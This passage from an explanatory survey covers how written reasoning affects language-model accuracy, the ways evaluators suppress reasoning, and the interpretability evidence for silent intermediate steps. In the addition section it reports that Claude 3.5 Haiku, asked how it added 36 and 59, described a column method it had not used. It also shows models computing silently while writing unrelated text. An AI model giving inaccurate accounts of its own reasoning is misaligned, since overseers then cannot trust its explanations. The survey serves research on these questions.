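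The 32% also appears to leave out brief changes. Models often switched to another answer for a few sentences and then switched back, so Datta and colleagues also calculated results that counted a change only if the new answer lasted for several sentences. Their published rates and sample sizes imply that about 37% of Qwen3-4B's answers changed if brief switches are included.

A change of answer isn't necessarily an improvement, so the researchers also measured accuracy when reasoning stopped early. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's activations after each sentence, whether the model's current answer matched its final one. Stopping when the classifier was confident enough saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by less than 2%. On the numerical problems, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by roughly 4%.

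These savings show that much of the later text isn't needed for accuracy, but not that the model could have skipped reasoning altogether. Most numerical answers stopped changing only after some reasoning, and a change can be identified as the last only once the reasoning is finished. The text after that change may include checks that confirmed the answer here but would have caught an error in another case.

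Ballon and colleagues found that accuracy rose fastest in the last 40% of the reasoning, which seems to conflict with the idea that the answer is decided early. The questions may explain part of the difference, since GPQA Diamond is harder than the main sets that Datta and colleagues used. Both results can also be true of the same data. If most answers settle early and don't change, the accuracy gains have to come from the remaining questions, which may settle late.

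### Testing one step at a time

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tried to find out which individual steps influence the answer. They mostly used small Qwen3 models with thinking off and collected 1,800 responses from each model to 180 mathematics problems. At each step, they had the model continue the response 50 times and counted how often it reached the original final answer. They measured a step's importance by comparing this rate before and after the step:

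importance = chance of reaching the final answer after the step − chance before it

A step counted as consequential if the researchers were at least 95% confident that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps met this standard.

The wording of a step was a poor guide to its importance. In one long geometry response, the model wrote two similar sentences suggesting that it might have made a mistake. The first did not change its chance of reaching the correct answer it eventually gave. The second led it to find a sign error in the position of a point and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the responses were also bad at identifying the important steps. The best one without special training scored about a ninth of what the researchers estimated was possible.

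A necessary calculation can have an importance of zero if the model would almost always do it, because when the researchers continued a response from before a step, the model could write an equivalent step and carry on. Du and colleagues make this point with the example of evaluating part of a logical expression. The result therefore doesn't show that a model could leave out the other 98% of its steps.

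The same problem affects the paper's explanation of why some models do better. Turning thinking on raised the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that were likely to end correctly at every step, including the first, from 24% to 61%. The paper describes such problems as "effectively solved before the response begins". But each continuation still included written reasoning. A model that always gets long multiplication right when it writes out the steps would also count as likely to succeed from the start, even if it always failed when asked for just the product.

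Consequential steps were more common on hard problems. Nearly all responses to AIME problems contained at least one, but fewer responses to GSM8K problems did. Yet Qwen3-32B's accuracy on GSM8K halved when it left out its reasoning. The two findings come from models of different sizes, but they are compatible because a model can need the whole worked solution even if it could easily reproduce any one step.

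Reasoning can also have no measurable influence on the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, 100 accounts of everyday conflicts and asked for a moral judgement. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained a reasoning step that measurably influenced the answer. When the prompt hinted at an answer, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. It still wrote out reasoning when given a hint, but its answer was usually predictable before the reasoning began.

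### When more text makes answers worse

Ballon and colleagues found that reasoning raised overall accuracy but made some answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, 7% to 11% of questions went from right with no reasoning to wrong with the full reasoning, and on MMLU-Pro 4% to 5% did. Many more went from wrong to right. The models also became more confident as they reasoned, whether their answers were right or wrong, so confidence after a long response isn't good evidence that the answer is correct.

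Some of the losses in accuracy had little to do with the quality of the reasoning. Qwen3-8B put boxed answers in 27% of its reasoning texts, which made it more likely to choose option A when it had to give a letter. Its accuracy rose for most of the response, then fell noticeably in the last 10%.

Written reasoning can lead a model to a wrong answer, and further reasoning doesn't always correct the mistake. The researchers took partial reasoning that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave it to another, usually stronger, model. On GPQA Diamond, when the second model received 80% of the text and had to answer immediately, it repeated the same wrong answer 50% to 66% of the time. Letting it continue reasoning first reduced this to between 30% and 57%. When it received only the first 20% of the text and could continue reasoning, it repeated the error 15% to 33% of the time.

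Longer responses also tended to be less accurate in this study. Ballon and colleagues think models write more when they are struggling, and note that they couldn't control for difficulty. The correlation therefore doesn't show that cutting a long response short would improve it, and when the researchers tried this, accuracy usually fell.

Asking for steps can lower accuracy on questions that don't need them. When Lei and colleagues told Qwen3-235B-A22B to think step by step, its accuracy on BoolQ fell from 90.4% to 87.3%. They used a sample of 1,000 questions, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

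A limit on response length can make reasoning look harmful when it isn't. Lei and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B solved 55.3% of MATH problems with thinking on and 69.1% with it off, and Qwen3-32B showed a similar drop. But both models were limited to 4,096 tokens with thinking on, which probably cut off many responses before they reached an answer. Qwen3-235B-A22B was limited to 8,192 tokens, and its accuracy on MATH was only 2.6 points lower with thinking on. On MMLU-Pro, turning thinking on lowered the two smaller models' accuracy by about 3 points and raised Qwen3-235B-A22B's by 4.

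## How can reasoning be kept out of a response, and what does each method distort?

A model told to give only the answer often still reasons in some of its responses. Evaluators who need bare answers can make the response start with the answer, close the think block early, limit the number of tokens, restrict which tokens the model may choose, or discard responses that contain reasoning. These methods can change when the model answers, whether a program can read the answer, or which questions count towards the score.

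### Prefilling the answer

A prefill is the opening of a model's response, written by the user for the model to continue. Lei and colleagues supplied the words "The answer is" and the start of an answer box, so the model's first token had to go inside the box. They tested the three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking off and collected 22,748 responses, 5,687 from each model. They left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash because they couldn't confirm that those models accept prefills.

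The prefill has to be in the response. When the researchers put the same words in the user's message instead, the models behaved much as they did with thinking off and no prefill. For example, Qwen3-32B gave no bare answers to GSM8K problems and got 93.6% right.

With the prefill in the response, 69.43% of responses contained only the answer. Average accuracy fell in every answer space, by 51 percentage points on open-ended problems.

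| Answer space | Answer-only, prefilled | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 81.46% | 83.85% | 74.66% |
| Multiple choice | 68.33% | 77.68% | 59.93% |
| Open-ended | 60.38% | 83.78% | 32.76% |

Many of the other responses had structures that are rare without a prefill:

- **Explanation after the answer.** Qwen3-235B-A22B put "no" in the box, then explained that a pear floats because it is less dense than water.
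- **A later correction.** Asked about a crab on a king-sized mattress, the same model boxed "yes", worked out that the crab's leg span was too large, and changed its answer to "no".
- **Reasoning inside the box.** On a GSM8K problem, it filled the box with "170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160".
- **An unusable first answer.** DeepSeek-V4-Flash left the box empty and then wrote "no", with the explanation that Hawaii is a state and not a territory.

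The researchers scored only the first box, so the crab response counts as "yes". In 17% of the open-ended responses, a later box differed from the first, though some may have differed only in notation. Another 1,856 responses, 8% of the total, had an unusable first box, and all but two came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The answer-only rate may include some responses with visible reasoning. The researchers removed the first box and looked for reasoning only in the text that remained, so they would have missed a calculation inside the box.

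### Missing reasoning or an unnatural format?

The prefill could lower accuracy by removing useful steps or by making the model begin unnaturally. The open-ended results for each model help separate these effects. The last column gives the share of responses with explicit inference outside the first box.

| Model | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, prefilled | Answer-only, prefilled | Explicit inference, prefilled |
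|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 79.5% | 18.6% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.9% | 33.6% | 88.0% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 85.6% | 40.7% | 94.5% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.2% | 38.3% | 58.1% | 36.7% |

The thinking-off accuracies give GSM8K and MATH equal weight, as the prefill sample does. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy comes from subtracting the other models' scores from the four-model total.

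Qwen3-235B-A22B provides the best evidence that missing reasoning matters. It lost 45 points even though it always produced a usable first box and rarely wrote anything else, so broken formatting can't explain the loss.

Qwen3-4B almost always reasoned, but only after it had given an answer. Its score of 18.6% is for its first guesses, and its final answers may have been much better.

Malformed answer boxes explain part of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drop in accuracy. About 457 of its 2,000 open-ended responses scored zero because the first boxed answer was unusable. Even if all of them had been right, its accuracy would have been about 61%, which is 26 points below its score with thinking off.

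On yes/no questions, broken boxes seem to account for most of the lost accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first answer was unusable in 28% of its responses. It got 56% of all questions right, but 77% of those with a usable first answer. None of the three Qwen models lost more than half a point after adjusting for the mix of questions. The prefill sample had a larger share of the harder StrategyQA questions than the two smaller models' earlier runs.

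Multiple-choice questions test the effect of the prefill's unnatural opening more directly, because Qwen3-32B gave bare answers about 99% of the time with either the strict instruction or the prefill. With MMLU and MMLU-Pro weighted equally, its accuracy was 75.9% with thinking off, 69.2% under the instruction and 68.1% with the prefill. Leaving out the steps therefore seems to have lowered this model's accuracy by about seven percentage points, and the unnatural opening by about one more. The open-ended results don't allow the same comparison, because Qwen3-32B still reasoned on most MATH problems when told not to.

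These comparisons are approximate because Lei and colleagues changed more than the opening words. In the prefill experiment, they used smaller samples for the two smaller Qwen models and let them write up to 8,192 tokens instead of 1,024. They also ran Qwen3-235B-A22B on their own hardware and used a different version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which might have affected how often it broke the box.

Prefilling can also produce more visible reasoning than a worded instruction. On yes/no questions, Qwen3-235B-A22B gave almost only bare answers under the strict instruction. With the prefill, only 58% of its responses were answer-only, and 34% contained explicit inference. An evaluator can avoid this by stopping generation as soon as the box closes. This doesn't affect the first answer, but it removes any correction that would have followed.

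### Closing the think block

An evaluator can fill in a reasoning model's thinking stage instead of its answer. Ma, He and colleagues (2025) did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, using the same kind of closed think block that Zhu and colleagues later gave QwQ-32B.

Despite the paper's title, the responses still contain written solutions. One problem gives two equations with logarithms and asks for the product xy. With thinking on, the model wrote 6,099 tokens. With the closed block, and a prompt explicitly telling it to answer directly "without any thinking process", it wrote 373 tokens that still included reasoning. It began "Let's solve the problem", recalled the rule for the logarithm of a power and applied it to the first equation.

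The paper therefore compares a shorter solution alone with long, exploratory reasoning followed by a solution. With no limit on length, the closed block reduced token use by a factor of 2.0 to 5.1. Accuracy was about the same on two sets of formal theorem-proving problems, but lower on the other benchmarks when the model had one attempt per problem. A formal proof consists of written steps, so the theorem-proving results can't show how well the model would do with bare answers.

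*AdaptThink* (2025) describes a simpler version, in which the researchers force the model's first token to be the marker that closes the thinking block. This leaves the block empty, as in Qwen3's off mode. They found that this could be both more accurate and more efficient than thinking on simpler questions, but it also skips only the thinking stage, so the model can still write out a solution.

### When the closing marker doesn't end the reasoning

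Other methods let a model think for a while and then insert the closing marker. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on four models and five benchmarks in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*. DEER stops the thinking when the model is confident enough in a trial answer. DynaSoR stops it when trial answers taken at regular intervals agree.

Sometimes the model continued reasoning and later wrote a second closing marker. The table shows how often this happened on average, including when the researchers skipped the thinking stage.

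| Model | DEER | DynaSoR | Thinking skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% | 60.3% |

An inserted marker often failed in two of the models and rarely in the other two. Size can't be the only reason for this difference, because the two 14-billion-parameter models behaved very differently. Koh and colleagues suggest that training also matters.

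The interruption seems to cause the problem. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH500, a second marker never appeared when the model had ended its own thinking, but one appeared in about 40% of cases when DEER had removed at least 90% of the reasoning.

The text before the second marker also resembled the interrupted reasoning. On AIME problems where DEER failed to stop this model, the model wrote a median of 4,674 tokens before the second marker, with 22 uses of "Wait". After the marker, it wrote a median of 463 tokens and typically didn't use the word.

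But a model can keep reasoning without writing a second marker. When thinking was skipped, Qwen3-14B never wrote a second marker, yet its responses averaged 2,903 tokens, compared with 822 for the text it wrote after a full thinking stage. The extra tokens were probably reasoning steps that the model would otherwise have put in the think block.

Preventing the second marker removes the sign that the model is still reasoning, but doesn't stop the reasoning. When the researchers blocked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B from writing another marker after DEER's, its average answer grew from 1,252 to 2,189 tokens and its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 69.4%.

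Increasing the attention from later tokens to the inserted marker worked better. It lowered the rate of second markers from 16.3% to 3.8% and shortened the answers to 667 tokens, which suggests that models keep reasoning partly because the marker receives too little attention. QwQ-32B's rate under DEER fell only from 33.9% to 28.0%, so that model may keep reasoning because of its training instead.

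Average accuracy for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B rose slightly, to 75.1%, but in the 99 responses to MATH500 problems that had continued reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. The additional reasoning had apparently made up for some of the reasoning DEER had cut.

A simpler fix was to add a phrase before the marker announcing the move to the answer. This almost eliminated second markers and kept accuracy at 74.6%. But the model had already written an average of 3,262 tokens in its think block, so this isn't evidence that it can do well with bare answers.

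### Limiting the number of tokens

A token cap stops the response at a fixed length. A cap of 30 tokens could cut off a response after "Let the width of the rectangle be w", leaving no answer to score. The same cap would probably allow "42 + 80 = 122, and one less is 121", which contains reasoning. A cap therefore favours models that reason briefly and questions that need few steps.

When a model reaches the token cap, evaluators can force it to answer. Ma and colleagues did this by closing the think block, if it was still open, and adding "Final Answer:" for the model to complete. At about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, the model got 51.3% of the problems right when it skipped the thinking stage and 28.9% when it didn't.

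The cap was more likely to cut off the longer reasoning, so this result doesn't show that thinking makes the model worse at mathematics. With about 3,500 tokens and one attempt at each problem, the model was more accurate when it used thinking.

The two conditions also had different length limits. The researchers measured the average length of the responses without a thinking stage, then capped the thinking responses slightly below that average. Without the thinking stage, the model could write more than the average on a hard problem and less on an easy one, whereas the thinking responses had the same cap on every problem.

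Caps on the thinking stage can fail the same way early exits do. Koh and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B sometimes continued reasoning after they inserted the closing marker at a thinking limit. A second cap on the visible response would stop the extra reasoning, but it could also cut off the answer.

### Restricting the output to allowed answers

The strictest way to keep reasoning out of the visible response is to allow only the answer, which can be done with constrained decoding. The software rules out every token that would break a chosen format and picks from the rest. If it allows only the letters A to D and stops after one token, the model cannot write out any reasoning.

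The software then rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens so that they add up to 1. For an allowed answer a:

p(a | allowed) = p(a) / total probability of all allowed answers

Suppose a model gives 90% probability to starting with "To", 6% to B and 4% to C. Restricting the output to answer letters raises the probability of B to 6/10, or 60%. But the model would normally have started a worked solution, which might have led to C. The restriction measures which letter is most probable before the model does any work, and it makes a weak preference look like a confident answer. It also prevents the model from declining to answer or saying that none of the options is right.

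Looser restrictions can leave room for reasoning. JSON, a common data format, divides a response into named fields, one of which can hold the reasoning. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, asked models for a reason and an answer, either in ordinary text or in a format such as JSON. They concluded that format restrictions reduce reasoning ability, and that stricter ones generally reduce it more.

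Some of their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the order of the fields matters. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to join the last letters of several words and respond in valid JSON, it put the answer before the reason in every response. The format allowed reasoning, but the model wrote it too late to inform the answer.

Results for GPT-4o-mini also suggest that the damage depends on how the restriction works. JSON mode guarantees only valid JSON, while a JSON schema also enforces the fields the evaluator specified.

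| Task | Ordinary text | JSON mode | JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Joining last letters | 83.1% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

The model scored slightly lower with the schema than with ordinary text on two tasks and slightly higher on the third. These differences of 1 to 3 points are smaller than the standard deviation of the ordinary-text scores across prompt wordings, so they are weak evidence that structured output harms reasoning.

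Output that can't be parsed can also look like poor reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% on GSM8K when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying fields, but 23.4% when it specified them. Parsing errors occurred in 60% of its JSON responses on this benchmark, which may explain much of the drop. But they can't explain every case, because LLaMA-3-8B scored 38 points lower with JSON than with ordinary text on the last-letter task, even though only 0.15% of its JSON responses had parsing errors.

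Restrictions can raise scores too. JSON mode made Gemini 1.5 Flash considerably more accurate at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers reduces mistakes in selecting one. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size today.

### Discarding responses that contain reasoning

An evaluator can also let the model respond freely and then score only the bare answers. This doesn't interfere with how the model writes, but the score then leaves out every question where the model wrote out its reasoning.

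Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions. The model gives bare answers to 40 of the easy questions and 10 of the hard ones, and reasons on the rest. Its bare answers are right 90% of the time on easy questions and 20% on hard ones.

| Questions | Total | Bare answers kept | Correct among those kept | Correct if all were bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40 | 36 | 45 |
| Hard | 50 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
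| All | 100 | 50 | 38 | 55 |

The kept responses score 38 out of 50, or 76%. If the model had given bare answers to all 100 questions, with the same accuracy in each group, it would have scored 55%. The evaluator graded every response correctly but still overstated the model's bare-answer accuracy by 21 points, because easy questions make up 80% of the kept responses but only half of the test.

Weighting the two groups equally corrects the bias in this example, since half of 90% plus half of 20% is 55%. But real questions vary in difficulty within each group, and if the model gave bare answers to the easiest hard questions, the weighted score would still be too high.

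The bias can also go the other way. Keeping only the bare answers Qwen3-32B gave to MMLU questions with thinking off would give more weight to the humanities, where the model was less accurate than in science.

Comparing models this way is even less reliable, because each model gives bare answers to a different set of questions. A ranking based on bare answers to open-ended problems under the strict instruction would compare GPT-5.4 on almost the whole test with Qwen3-235B-A22B on about 17 of 2,000 problems.

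Repeating each question until the model gives a bare answer would keep more questions, but the responses would still be selected. If a model gives a bare answer once in 50 attempts, that response may have begun in an unusual way that also affects whether the answer is right. At temperature zero, repeating the question would usually produce the same reasoned response.

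## What can a model work out while writing only the answer?

Models can solve some multi-step problems without writing out the steps. In Lei and colleagues' tests, for example, at least 40% of Qwen3-32B's bare answers to GSM8K problems were right with thinking off. The model must have done the work in its internal activations or recalled an answer from its training.

### The limit of a single forward pass

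The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a forward pass can carry out, but the network can do many operations in parallel, which reduces the number of sequential steps some problems need. For example, adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven sequential steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs until one remains, takes three.

A longer answer gives the model more passes, but the model still has to choose the first token in a single pass. This is a problem when the start of an answer depends on the end of the question. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, while 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000. A model that writes the sum from left to right has to work out every carry before it writes the first digit.

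Theorists make the limit precise by fixing the number of layers and letting the questions get longer. On their usual assumptions, a transformer with no written steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve if each gate can check whether enough of its inputs are on. The class includes adding two long numbers, but probably not tracking five cups through an ever longer list of swaps.

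Writing out steps raises the limit on what a transformer can solve. If the number of steps can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square, a transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of operations that also grows as a fixed power of that length.

These results are limited evidence about what a real model can do. The proofs assume that activations store numbers with limited precision. They describe what happens as questions grow without limit, so we can't use them to work out how many steps a particular model can manage on a 50-word problem. The claim about the cups depends on an unproved conjecture that most complexity theorists accept. A proof that a transformer can solve a problem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

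### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Researchers have to examine a real model's activations to find out which steps it carries out silently. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined those of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

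The researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the network's own neurons. One feature might be active in text about Texas, and another just before the model names a capital. They drew a graph of how the features active on this prompt affected one another. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activated features that push the model to name a capital. Together, these led to "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

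The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested it by changing the same groups of features in the original model.

| Change to the activations | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model continues with something other than a capital |
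| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California swap is the best evidence for the intermediate step. If the model had only memorised a sentence linking Dallas with Austin, replacing its representation of Texas shouldn't have produced the capital of California. The researchers had also labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

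### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for adding 36 and 59 is less familiar. It works out the rough size of the sum and the last digit in parallel:

- **Rough size:** features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to "the sum is near 92".
- **Last digit:** features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to "the sum ends in 5".

The model combines the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the column method that schools teach, which it had not used.

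Interventions support the division into two paths. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened and the rough-size path stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so this account doesn't fully explain the last digit.

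Lindsey and colleagues found that the same "6 plus 9" feature was also active in text that contains no addition problem. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year, 1995. Replacing it with a "9 plus 9" feature changed the prediction to 1998. Because the feature works in both contexts, it is more than a memorised answer to 36 + 59.

The model can also calculate with a result it has not written down. It correctly completed "(4 + 5) * 3" with 27. In the graph for this prompt, the features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering 9, but the multiplication that followed also led the network to use 9 as an input to the next step.

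Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. That rate measures how often their method worked, not how often Claude 3.5 Haiku takes intermediate steps, which could be more or less often. Even the published graphs cover only a small fraction of what the network does.

A newsletter article about this research, *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, calls the silent steps "unprompted reasoning". That phrase could equally describe the written steps that Lei and colleagues counted.

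### Replacing an unspoken step

A later study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026), tested whether silent steps affect answers, using a larger set of questions. Researchers developed a tool for the study called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activations at a given layer makes the model more likely, on average over 1,000 prompts, to write that token immediately or later on. The lens can turn a set of activations into a short list of words that the model is disposed to write, even if it never writes them.

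One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, replacing each intermediate concept with another of the same kind. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

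Swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. If the pattern for "spider" had already contained part of the pattern for "8", swapping the animals would also have swapped the answers, and both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

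The failed trials don't show that the model skipped the intermediate step. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers describe it as an incomplete approximation. Swaps were also less reliable for some kinds of concept, including number words.

An arithmetic problem shows most clearly how a model works through several steps in sequence. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the position where it had to produce the answer, 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the network, 42 about 8 percentage points deeper, and 49 only in the final layers. Further interventions confirmed that each value affected the calculation at the depth where it topped the list. Because 49 appeared so late, there was little room for a fourth operation, though the network might start sooner on a longer problem.

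A model can work on a problem silently while writing unrelated text. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

The researchers also removed the ten patterns most active in the lens at each position, across a range of layers. With the strongest version, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero. Scores on MMLU hardly changed, perhaps because many of its questions require recalling or recognising a fact. On GSM8K, accuracy fell much more when the model answered directly than when it wrote out its reasoning. The researchers think written steps reduce the need to hold intermediate results internally, which would help explain why bare answers to these problems are so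 much less accurate.

A network can compute things that the lens doesn't show. When Claude had to continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no line length appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The network had also used the length to break the lines, but apparently through activations that the lens doesn't capture.

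### Two-step questions with no written reasoning

Interventions can show that a silent step affected a particular answer, but not how often models get such questions right. To measure that, researchers ask models two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, and don't let them write out any reasoning.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested each step separately, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They first checked whether mentioning the song increased the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder. They then checked whether increasing that recall made the model better at using what it knew about his mother. For some types of relation, they found evidence of both steps in more than 80% of prompts. On average, though, the evidence was strong only for the first step, which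 was also the only one that improved with model size.

A correct answer can also come from a shortcut. One question in Yang, Kassner and colleagues' *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" many times and could give that answer without working out the year. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

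In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers ran a stricter test by training models on invented facts. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. No earlier text could have connected Kevin with Python's creator, so the model must have combined the new fact with one it already knew. When both facts were invented, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed if they had learned the facts separately, but succeeded if the facts appeared together in training or in the prompt.

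Models can fail to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that models tended to guess at random when the prompt also contained distracting facts. For example, a prompt might say that Anna's brother is Ben, who lives in Lima, and that Carl's brother is Dev, who lives in Oslo. Asked where Anna's brother lives, a model that guesses would be as likely to answer Oslo as Lima.

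Commercial models have enough layers to answer these questions, so they probably fail because their training didn't produce the right mechanism. Guo and colleagues trained a much shallower transformer, with only three layers, on artificial questions of the same kind. Its accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then abruptly rose to 100%.

Depth may matter more when a model has to recall the facts from its weights. Lindsey and colleagues cite research in which models found the intermediate fact in layers too late to look up the next one. Writing down the intermediate fact would solve this problem.

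Recent models do better, but their performance still falls quickly as the number of steps rises. In a test from January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to recall that Nikola Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. The questions used facts the models had already learned, and the models had to answer immediately.

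| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Adding a third fact cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by nearly half and Claude Opus 4's by more than three-quarters. Newer models don't always do better, since Claude Opus 4 outperformed its successor, Claude Opus 4.5.

### Repeating the prompt

A model sometimes gives better bare answers if it reads the prompt twice. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models with the whole prompt repeated. When the models were asked not to reason, repetition won 47 of 70 comparisons with the ordinary prompt and lost none.

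Their explanation is that most language models process each token using only the tokens before it. If a prompt lists four options before the question, the model processes the options before it reaches the question. If the prompt is repeated, the model can use the question from the first copy when it processes the options in the second.

Repetition changes what information is available at each position in the prompt, without lengthening the response or giving the network more layers. Some wrong bare answers must therefore result from the order of the prompt rather than too few steps.

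With reasoning enabled, repeating the prompt made little difference or helped slightly. The researchers note that reasoning models often learn to repeat parts of the user's request, so they may already get much of the benefit of repetition. Restating a question could therefore improve an answer, even though Lei and colleagues' judge would label the restatement paraphrase, not reasoning.

An earlier study, *Asking Again and Again* (2024), found instead that repeating the question neither raised nor lowered performance on three question-answering datasets. The study repeated only the question, not the whole prompt, and used different datasets, so the two results don't directly conflict. But they suggest that the gain depends on the task.

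### Training a model to do without the written steps

A model that needs written steps to solve a problem may later learn to solve it without them. Zhang and Parkes (2023) showed this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator*, where a small model taught itself to add longer and longer numbers.

They first trained the model on sums of up to six digits, both with and without written steps. It could then use written steps to add numbers one digit longer almost perfectly, but it remained poor at giving the answers directly. The researchers used the first ability to train the second:

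1. The model wrote out one step of a longer sum, which reduced it to a sum with one digit fewer.
2. It guessed the complete answer directly from there.
3. It repeated these two steps several times, and the most common guess became the accepted answer.
4. The researchers trained the model to give that answer immediately, with no written steps.

The model had to master both methods at each length before moving on to the next. It reached 29 digits without seeing any correct answers for sums longer than six digits. Training stopped there because errors had built up in the answers the model generated for itself.

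Experience with one model therefore can't establish that a type of problem requires written steps. But this kind of training might not work on every problem. In theory, a network of fixed depth can add numbers of any length. The same training would probably fail at some point on the five cups, because a long enough list of swaps should exceed what any fixed number of layers can follow.

The model also had more than one pass to add the numbers. It handled text one character at a time, so a 29-digit answer took at least 29 passes. All of those characters were part of the answer, so the response was still bare.

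### Measuring activity inside the network

Some researchers look for a general sign of internal reasoning instead of tracing particular steps. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, propose a score called StALT, which measures how much a model's activations change as it writes. For a response of T tokens, it is:

StALT = 1/(T − 1) × Σₜ Σₗ W[t, l] · Δ[t, l]

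Here, Δ[t, l] is the change in layer l's activations from the previous token to token t. The weight W[t, l] is larger for layers whose activations differ more from those of the layer below. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no earlier response token to compare with.

In reasoning models, correct responses tended to have higher scores than wrong ones, especially in mathematics and science. The difference was smaller in subjects such as history and law, and in models without a thinking mode. Correct responses also tend to be shorter, but the score still helped predict correctness among Qwen3-4B responses of similar length.

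This is a correlation between activity and correct answers. Furuya and Tanimura also changed how much reasoning a task required, and the score changed as they expected. That supports a link between the score and reasoning, but it doesn't show that the activity produces the answer. To test that, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes, as Lindsey and colleagues did by replacing Texas with California, and Liu and Honavar did by removing movement along their leakage direction.

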